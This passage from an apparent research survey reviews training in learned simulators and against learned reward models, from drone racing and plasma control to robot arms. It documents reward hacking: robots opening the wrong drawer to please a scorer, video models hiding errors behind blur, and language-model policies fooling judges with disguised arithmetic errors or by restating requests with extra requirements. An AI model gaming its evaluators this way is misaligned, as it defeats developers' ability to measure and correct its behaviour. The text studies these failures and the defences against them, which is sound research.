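4. **Add the errors to the simulator.** Position errors varied from flight to flight, so the simulator drew random errors with a similar pattern. Acceleration errors were mostly repeatable, so the simulator averaged the corrections from the five most similar recorded moments. For example, if the real drone had accelerated by 1.5 metres per second squared less than predicted in similar turns, the simulator subtracted 1.5.
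5. **Train further.** The policy practised for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. It then raced using only the sensors and computer on board.

The 50 seconds covers only these corrections, and Kaufmann and colleagues had also fitted the equations for air resistance to real flight data from the same track. The corrections clearly mattered. In tests with more realistic simulated conditions, three rival methods that lacked such data could not complete a single lap, while Swift's method succeeded in every condition.

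A second round of real flights and further training made almost no difference for Swift, whereas the humanoid that learned to lift a box needed seven rounds. This is probably because Swift's equations already described most of the drone's motion, so the remaining errors were small and regular. A video model of a hand and a box can make much larger errors, such as showing the box move without being touched.

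#### The races

The champions had a week to practise on the track, a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Each race was three laps.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, or 60%. With so few races, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 79%, so the wins alone can't show that Swift was the better racer. Lap times are stronger evidence. Swift's fastest race was half a second faster than the best human time, and over hundreds of laps its times were faster on average and more consistent. However, human pilots may slow down when they are ahead to avoid a crash.

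Part of Swift's advantage came from its hardware. The delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had data from motion sensors that the pilots lacked. But its camera took only 30 images per second, a quarter as many as theirs. Swift also flew tighter turns. In the hardest one, a descending half-loop, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift plans further ahead than people, who seem to plan only as far as the next gate. Someone rating the first part of the turn by eye could easily have preferred the route that was slower overall.

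The designers could not fly like this, and they did not need to judge each movement, because the winner was clear from the clock and the gates. The task was very narrow, though. Swift had a map of the track and depended on the gates looking as they had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. It was not trained to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do. Its reward also did not account for the opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Four of its ten losses came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

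Racing drones have continued to improve. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots, including former world champions, in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

### A plasma controller trained on past experiments

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Higher pressure produces more fusion, but it can set off a *tearing instability*, in which the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break. This can cause a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. Physicists can check whether a plasma is close to tearing by simulating it, but the simulation is far too slow to use during an experiment.

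Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, learned a faster model from past experiments at DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States. Magnetic sensors had recorded when tearing occurred. From measurements of the plasma and the settings of the machine, the model predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later and a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of tearing. The team then trained a controller in this model to adjust the heating power and the shape of the plasma. If β is the predicted pressure, T the predicted risk and k a chosen limit on risk, the reward was

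R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

With k = 0.5, a pressure of 2.3 scores 2.3 points if the risk is 0.4, but −0.1 points if the risk is 0.6. The reward therefore strongly favors keeping the risk below the limit and raising the pressure only when that is safe.

Each training step began with real measurements from the archive. The controller chose its settings, and the model predicted the result 25 milliseconds ahead. Errors therefore could not build up over a long simulated episode. This horizon is much shorter than in the Minecraft or robot experiments, which probably made the learned model much easier to trust. The short horizon also limits what the method can discover, because the reward does not count benefits that appear a second later.

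Seo and colleagues tested the controller in one experimental session. Under conventional control at a high target pressure, one plasma developed a tearing instability after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. With the learned controller, the plasma survived to the planned end of the run at k = 0.5 and k = 0.7. At the strictest setting, k = 0.2, the controller failed. It kept cutting the heating power until it reached a minimum that operators had set for other reasons and that the simulator had not included, so it could not cut the power further when an instability developed. In a fourth run, the plasma disrupted after an unrelated fault in the control of its electric current.

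Across the session, all but one of the earlier runs disrupted, compared with two of the runs under the new controller. But the team did not assign runs to the two methods at random, and a handful of runs gives only a rough idea of reliability. The predicted risk, another of the paper's measures, stayed below the limit throughout the successful run, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the prediction came from the same model that had trained the controller. The plasma's survival is independent evidence because it doesn't depend on the model being right.

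The designers could not calculate the safe path in real time, and no person could steer a plasma by hand at this speed, but the designers could still observe whether the plasma disrupted. Seo and colleagues compared the policy with conventional automatic control rather than human operators, and they call the work a proof of concept.

### Dreamer 4: better than imitation, worse than players

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent described earlier, trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a random world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe, a later step, in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players need 20 minutes on average to find one.

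These results are good compared with imitation. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, learned to copy the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Training in imagination clearly improved on what Dreamer 4 had learned by copying. It helped most with the hardest items and also made the agent faster at reaching each step. The agent may still not have surpassed the people it copied, because imitation often leaves a policy much worse than the people it imitates.

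Two design choices guarded against the failures described in earlier sections. Half of the training data came from recordings selected because the player completed one of 20 set tasks. Hafner and colleagues did not fit the model's dynamics to that half, because doing so would have made the model too optimistic. They also penalized the policy for moving too far from the version trained to imitate human play.

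A person tested the world model itself by playing inside it with a mouse and keyboard, and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier model tested, the player completed only 5, partly because that model generated large structures the player hadn't built after a few blocks were placed. Even the new model sometimes changed the items in the player's inventory, and its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds. These flaws matter in a task that lasts 20 minutes or more.

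The researchers could have played the game better than the Dreamer 4 agent, and the game recorded every item the agent obtained. Dreamer 4 is therefore evidence that a learned simulator can teach long tasks from recordings alone, but the agent did not have to exceed human ability. The team also trained a world model on robot videos but did not use it to train a robot.

### Robot arms trained in learned simulators

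World-Gymnast is the most informative of the robot studies here because it compares four ways of training the same kind of policy. The first imitated human demonstrations. The second also imitated episodes that the world model generated and a separate AI model marked as successful. The third and fourth used reinforcement learning, one in a conventional simulator called SIMPLER and the other in the world model. Sharma and colleagues tested the policies on a physical arm, with 50 attempts per task.

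| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrations and imagined successes | SIMPLER | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 45% | 68% |

The second column shows that access to a world model isn't enough. Copying apparent successes from the world model barely helped, even though the policy had generated as many imagined steps as in the fourth method. Sharma and colleagues suggest that copying is more vulnerable than reinforcement learning to hallucinated successes and the judge's mistakes. Reinforcement learning also reinforces false successes, but it keeps generating new attempts as the policy changes.

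The team also tried training from the first camera image of a real test. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at the other tasks. This tradeoff may be acceptable for a robot that does one job, but not for a general household robot.

In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a more delicate task, fitting a square piece over a stick with 5 millimetres to spare. They trained a policy on 200 human demonstrations, then recorded 128 of its own attempts, including failures, and used them to adapt the world model. After training in the model, the policy succeeded in 21 of 30 real trials, compared with 16 for the original policy and 18 for one that learned directly from the recorded attempts by comparing successes with failures. A difference of five trials in 30 could easily be due to chance.

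The evidence from a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality, is stronger. Over four tasks with 128 starting positions each, WMPO raised average success from 34% to 47% using 128 recorded attempts per task, and to 58% using 1,280. The best alternative reached 42% with 1,280. Zhu and colleagues also saw that when the square got stuck against the stick, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out, while the new one lifted the square, realigned it and tried again. This useful behavior was absent from the training demonstrations, but any person would do the same.

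In a similar study, *World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm on six tasks, including opening a drawer and picking up an apple. The results for each task add up to 72 successes in 120 trials before training in the world model and 112 after it. (The paper gives the starting average as 68.3%, but its counts come to 60%.) The gain is much smaller when measured against diffusion policy, a better imitation method that reached 106 without a world model. The scene and the robot also started in the same position every time, so the trials give little evidence of how the policy would perform in a different setting.

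In all three robot studies, the designers could do the tasks by hand but could not easily write a program to do them. They could also see whether each real attempt had worked. These tasks therefore belong to the first case of "beyond human judgment".

### Which systems surpassed people?

| System | Dynamics used in training | Real test | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Exact rules | Thousands of games against top programs | Better |
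| MuZero | Learned, with constant real play | Board games and 57 Atari games | Better at the board games and many Atari games |
| Swift | Physics equations with learned corrections | 25 races on one track | Slightly better |
| Plasma controller | Learned from past experiments | A few runs in one session | Not compared |
| Dreamer 4 | Learned from recorded play | 1,000 episodes | Much worse |
| World-Gymnast | Learned from robot recordings | 50 trials on each of four tasks | Not compared |
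| WMPO | Learned from robot recordings | 30 trials on one task | Not compared |

None of these systems met all three criteria: learning its dynamics entirely from data, training without real practice, and being shown to beat skilled people. MuZero comes closest on learned dynamics and beating people, but it could play unlimited real games during training. The plasma controller did a job that no person could do by hand, though it had to look only 25 milliseconds ahead.

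The most impressive results, such as AlphaZero's, are weak evidence that a purely learned simulator could train a system to go beyond human ability, because they depended on exact rules, real trials that were easy to run, or well-understood physics. That doesn't make it impossible. The robot projects attempted tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, so matching a person would already be a large achievement. They also started from policies that often failed.

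People could also check the final result of all these systems by counting the points, watching the drone cross the line or seeing the eggplant in the sink. The designers could therefore judge the outcome themselves, even though they often couldn't judge the actions that led to it.

### Learned or conventional simulators?

Robotics researchers disagree about which kind of simulator will matter most. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robotics will follow the path of language models, where developers first train a large model to imitate people and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The second step is needed because imitation alone leaves robots too unreliable, and people can't supply corrections for every new task. The remaining problem is where to do the reinforcement learning. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in copying real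 scenes into a traditional simulator, training the robot there and returning it to the real world.

World Labs is investing in this approach. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the purchase of SceniX, a company that turns real robots and their surroundings into simulations. The aim is to turn one physical task into many controllable versions, so that a robot can practise with different objects, clutter and lighting. World Labs also develops generative world models and plans to make them more physically realistic, so it isn't relying on conventional simulators alone.

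Swift is probably the best evidence for Vedder's side. The errors left by its equations were small enough to correct with less than a minute of flight data. A conventional simulator also records where every object is, so a program can often check success directly instead of judging it from images. If a value such as a drawer's friction is wrong, an engineer can find it and change it. Hand-written physics can still contain bugs that a policy exploits, but it is less likely than a learned model to let a box slide across a table with nothing touching it.

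Swift's simulator also had the advantage of speed, running about 33,000 steps per second across its 100 drones. Dreamer 4's world model generates 21 frames per second on a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, one stream would need 55 days to produce 100 million frames, although developers can run many streams at once. Amigo and colleagues used a small second model to guide training partly because large world models require so much computation in reinforcement learning.

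The argument for learned simulators is that many scenes are hard to model by hand. A fairly short list of equations describes a drone's flight, but a kitchen contains cloth, food, liquids and hundreds of objects that touch each other. Someone has to build each of these for a conventional simulator, while World-Gymnast needs only an image and an instruction. Its policy also succeeded more often on the real robot arm, averaging 68% against 45% for the policy trained in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator, even though SIMPLER had digital copies of the test scenes. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

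But the two training methods differed in more than their dynamics. The original policy almost never finished most tasks in SIMPLER, so a pass-or-fail reward gave it almost nothing to learn from. Sharma and colleagues added partial rewards of 0.1 for each of five conditions, such as grasping or lifting an object, and gave 1 for success. A policy that met all five conditions could earn as much by holding an eggplant for two steps as by putting it in the sink. The paper doesn't establish whether this happened, but it could have lowered SIMPLER's results for reasons unrelated to its physics. The methods also used different training tasks, seven in SIMPLER and 17 in the world model.

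Closing the drawer was the only task that the original policy often completed in SIMPLER, and the only one on which training in SIMPLER worked better in reality, with 74% against 62%. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, but it fits the idea that SIMPLER's main problem was a lack of early successes to reinforce, and not only inaccurate physics.

A fairer test would start with the same policy and give both simulators the same tasks, reward and real recordings. It would also count the hours people spent building each scene, since saving that labor is the main argument for learning the simulator. The better simulator could still differ by task. Conventional physics simulators have an obvious advantage for rigid objects with known shapes, while learned models may be the only practical choice for folding laundry or cooking. A hybrid could use equations where they work well and learn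 the rest, as Swift did.

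## Experiments that optimize policies against learned reward models

The robots trained in imagination depended on a scorer as well as a simulator, and the scorer was often learned too. Many experiments isolate the learned scorer, or reward model, by using exact dynamics or a task with no dynamics, so any gap between the score and the true result comes from the reward model.

### How true reward rises and then falls

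In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, because tracking true reward throughout training would have taken a huge number of human ratings. They treated the gold model's scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy while also scoring its answers with the gold model.

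They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. To measure how far either method had moved the policy π from its starting point π₀, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over π's answers of log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

If a trained policy always gives an answer that the original policy gave once in 1,000 tries, its KL divergence from the original policy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5.9, and best-of-60,000 about 10.

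The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √KL and two fitted constants a and b, the gold score R followed

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Since KL is the square of d, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

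Under fairly mild assumptions, random errors alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as in the optimizer's curse, but would never make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

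Larger proxies and more labels both reduced overoptimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty, which developers often add to prevent overoptimization, did not raise the gold score at a given KL, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This seems reassuring for training more capable systems, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and these were GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. The gold model was also correct by definition, so the experiment measured how well a proxy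 stands in for its labeler and could not detect the labeler's mistakes.

### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL that training is allowed to use, the largest gain in true reward grows roughly as

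√(min{log M, K})

So the allowed KL should grow with log M. A smaller allowance wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

The proof treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, so the rule could have been too pessimistic for them. But the rule still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with real reward models, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

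Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. As with the patched world models, the benefit depends on someone supplying correct labels for the new behavior.

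### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell, so a developer with access to it would have seen the problem. Luo and colleagues found a fault that can grow while true success is rising. They trained the policy on Robometer's scores in the simulated task described earlier, where a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the upper drawer, which was already partly open, moved more than 20 millimetres further.

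They ran the training five times and tested each resulting policy from the same 512 starting conditions. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points on average, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. As a control, they trained five more policies on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. Those policies improved at least as much, with almost no change in wrong-drawer failures. A second learned reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same fault as Robometer.

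The team then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials for the original policy and 120 for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
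| Repaired Robometer | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

On the real arm, training on Robometer nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures. The failure rate was 14 percentage points higher than for policies trained on the simulator's record, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The rates would probably differ in other scenes, since here a half-open drawer beside the right one makes the mistake easy. The last row of the table shows results with a repair described below.

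### Why the accuracy check missed it

Developers commonly test a reward model by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The 85% and 54% given earlier for Robometer are AUROCs of 0.850 overall and 0.539 between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the original policy's 424 failures, 72 (17%) opened the wrong drawer and 352 (83%) failed in some other way, usually by achieving very little. Robometer's AUROC against that second group was 0.914, so

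0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76, so the test mostly measures whether the scorer can recognize an attempt that made no progress.

Robometer could detect that a drawer had opened, but not whether it was the right one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

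### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple formula explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose an attempt can end in several ways. Let qᵢ be the share of attempts that end in outcome i before training, pᵢ the share afterwards, and rᵢ the reward for that outcome. Training with a KL penalty of weight β chooses the shares that maximize

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot bring any improvement. That requires rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ) to be the same number for every outcome, and rearranging gives

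pᵢ = qᵢ · exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the shares add up to 1. So training multiplies each outcome's share by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimization.

Suppose a drawer policy starts with 20% successes, 15% wrong-drawer failures and 65% other failures, and the reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, respectively. The calculation below uses β = 0.5.

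| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 41% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.79 | 33% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, and other failures less common, even though the reward model ranks success highest. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.33 here. Robometer's real averages were similar, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall.

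Stronger optimization changes the result, and the direction of the change depends on which outcome has the higher score. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β, first with the scores above and then with the top two swapped, so that the wrong drawer earns 0.8 and success earns 0.7.

| β | Success, correct order | Wrong drawer, correct order | Success, swapped | Wrong drawer, swapped |
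|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 25% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 22% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 9% | 15% | 85% |

With the swapped scores, success rises from 20% to 35% and then drops below its starting level, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A developer who stopped at β = 0.5 would see success improve under either scorer and could not tell which one they had.

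In the correctly ordered case, strong optimization eventually removes the wrong-drawer failures. But the example gives every attempt of one kind the same score, whereas real scores vary and strong optimization favors the highest-scoring attempts. In a study that started from a different policy and drawer layout, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues also observed the later decline directly, in one set of experiments where training could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the policy. Under one training algorithm, training settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success fell.

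### Predicting the fault before training

The formula needs only the original policy's attempts and their scores, so it can predict a fault before any training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone.

The original policy picked a cube by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a right one, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes rather than between wrong stacks and all attempts. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube was there. With a similar red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and right ones 0.55, so the team predicted that training would favor the decoy. Wrong stacks then rose from 20% to 69%. When the team swapped the two cubes, they predicted that training would not favor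 the decoy, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero while success reached 88%. They also correctly predicted the result of a third arrangement, which added a blue decoy.

Across nine studies of the two tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true reward did. The team made seven of those predictions before training. Each check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

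The check requires someone to think of the failure in advance and be able to recognize it. In a simulator, the recorded drawer positions are enough to identify the failure. On a real robot, a person could label a few hundred videos. Neither method would reveal the cracked runner deep inside the cabinet.

### Repairing the reward

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without collecting any labels. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer closed, so the attempt looked as if it had achieved nothing.

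This lowered the average score for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. The formula then predicted that such failures would not increase, and they did not increase during training (last row of the earlier results table). In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. Giving no reward whenever another object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers slightly.

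The repair relies on a conventional simulator that stores each object separately. A world model that generates video has no list of objects to put back, so a developer would need another way to edit the scene. The repair also targets one known type of error, and Robometer may have others.

### Rewards for training the world model itself

Developers also use learned rewards to improve world models, as in the DreamTrue project. The video generator is then the policy, and it can exploit the scorer just as a robot can. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained robot video models against two general-purpose video scorers. They found videos that scored well by hiding errors behind blur or shadow, by barely moving, by simplifying the background, or by breaking the laws of physics while appearing to follow the instruction.

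Their replacement scorer first describes what is visible in the video without having seen the instruction, which makes it less likely to report the result it was told to expect. It separately lists what the task requires, then compares the two and inspects doubtful frames again. Before any adjustments, the score is

(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

where T stands for task completion, P for physical plausibility and V for visual quality, each between 0 and 1. A beautiful and physically perfect video of a drawer that stays shut would earn 0.3 from this formula. A further rule therefore sets the score to zero when the video shows that the task failed, or when it leaves an essential part of the task unverifiable.

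The new scorer gave fewer undeserved rewards in tests on fixed sets of videos. But Li and colleagues had developed it through 16 versions on those same videos, so the results provide little evidence about new kinds of exploit. Refusing credit for anything unverifiable is a sensible default, but it leaves training without a signal on tasks whose success nobody can verify.

### Language-model judges that accept persuasive errors

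For language models, the scorer is often another language model that judges whether an answer is correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested such a judge without giving it a reference answer. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to produce more answers like those it had accepted. Zhou checked the answers against known solutions but never used those solutions in training.

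The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient, so the problem came from the reward, not the training method.

Accuracy was low because Zhou had deliberately stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, it got about 84% right before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers that the judge accepts add to it. Easy problems are therefore fairly safe, but the gap can be large when a system is working at the limit of its ability and gets many answers wrong.

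*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares judges of different strength on the same kind of problem. The policy in the table had half a billion parameters. In the last row, a check against the known answers replaced the judge.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
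| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Known answers | – | 33% → 32% |

Training against the two weakest judges seriously reduced the small policy's accuracy, and training against the best judge left it flat. The flat result is weak evidence about the best judge, because this policy hardly improved even when trained on the known answers. A policy three times as large gives a fairer comparison. It gained about 5 points when trained on the known answers, but had no detectable gain when trained against any of the judges.

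Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was fooled more than the slightly smaller Qwen judge, so size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a judge is fooled. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges with a higher AUROC before training were fooled less.

One of the errors was a simple addition mistake in a problem that asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people. The policy correctly calculated that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model several times larger than the policy, accepted the answer. Current models would not miss this error, but they could miss an equally well-disguised one in a problem that is hard for them.

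Besides hiding errors, stronger policies can influence the criteria a judge applies. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. One policy did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. It had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, which could lead the judge to mark down the competing answer for missing them.

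### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou found an effective fix. Asking the judge to recompute the solution while it looked at the proposed answer did not help much, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own final answer before judging, with the proposed answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. Training against this version of the judge prevented the problem from developing.

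A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems.

By the same reasoning, the repair works only where the judge can already solve the problem, so it cannot provide a reliable signal on problems beyond the judge's ability. If the judge is wrong 60% of the time, the limit is 60%, which offers little protection. Such a judge would also reject most correct answers, so training would discourage the policy from surpassing the judge.

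### Combining several reward models

Another common defense is an *ensemble*, which combines several reward models and gives a high score only when they all do. If three models each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1% of wrong answers. If they all make the same errors, the ensemble will still accept 10%.

Yang and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it. Zhou tested a strict ensemble that accepted an answer only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. The ensemble accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% after the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone. Training directly against the ensemble did not solve the problem.

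The judges came from different companies but made similar mistakes. In one test, all three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. Zhou attributes this to each judge responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, making an answer look more plausible raises its score from every judge, and no voting rule can correct that. An ensemble of world models has the same weakness when all its members learned from the same recordings.

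An ensemble is still useful when its members rely on different evidence. Pairing Zhou's independent solver with a judge of plausibility would work better than pairing two such judges, and a program that runs the code would be better than either.

### Judges that learn from their own verdicts

If a fixed judge falls behind the policy, training it further without new evidence can make things worse. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, five answers agree on the wrong result, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training rewards the error, so next time perhaps seven of the eight will agree on it. Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which this kind of majority voting improved performance at first but ended in collapse as the model learned to give the same template answer.

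*SPELL* (2025) trains a single language model in three roles. A questioner writes questions about a set of documents, a responder answers them, and a verifier judges the answers. Yang and colleagues report that when the verifier learned only from majority votes over its own judgments, its errors built up until it labeled every answer correct. SPELL limits this drift by also checking the verifier on questions that have rule-based answers. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues argue more generally that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

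Updating a reward model on its own scores can work. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that receives some of the policy's internal activity as an extra input. As the policy trains, the reward model keeps learning from pairs of answers that it scored highest and lowest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, this method raised the policy's win rate by 5 to 8 percentage points over ordinary training. The update changes only a small part of the reward model, which may help keep it stable. But the pairs carry no new information about what people want, so if the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round, the update reinforces the mistake.

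### Can a reward model exceed its labelers?

A reward model fitted to labels from many people can learn the majority view and become more reliable than any single labeler. If five people each judge correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 25 people it is right about 98% of the time. The model may also learn a general principle that people apply inconsistently, which is the hope behind weak-to-strong training. Neither effect removes an error that most labelers share.

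A learned scorer can do far better than people when its labels come from results rather than opinions. For example, AlphaZero's neural network learned to judge positions by training on the results of finished games.

This also makes it hard to measure whether a scorer has surpassed people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked language models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers labeled the pairs, discussing their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 comparisons where they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

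With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the models' shortfall is probably real, but small differences between models could be chance. The low scores are good evidence that these models do not reproduce expert preferences about research, but weaker evidence that their judgment is worse. If the experts preferred the better proposal in 80% of pairs, a perfect judge would score only 80%. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were worth doing.

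*TasteVal* (2026) measured research judgment by results instead. An AI system or a human expert chose which machine-learning experiments to run, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt. The two benchmarks tested different models on different kinds of research, so their results do not contradict each other. But a model can outperform experts only on a test that does not treat their opinion as the correct answer.

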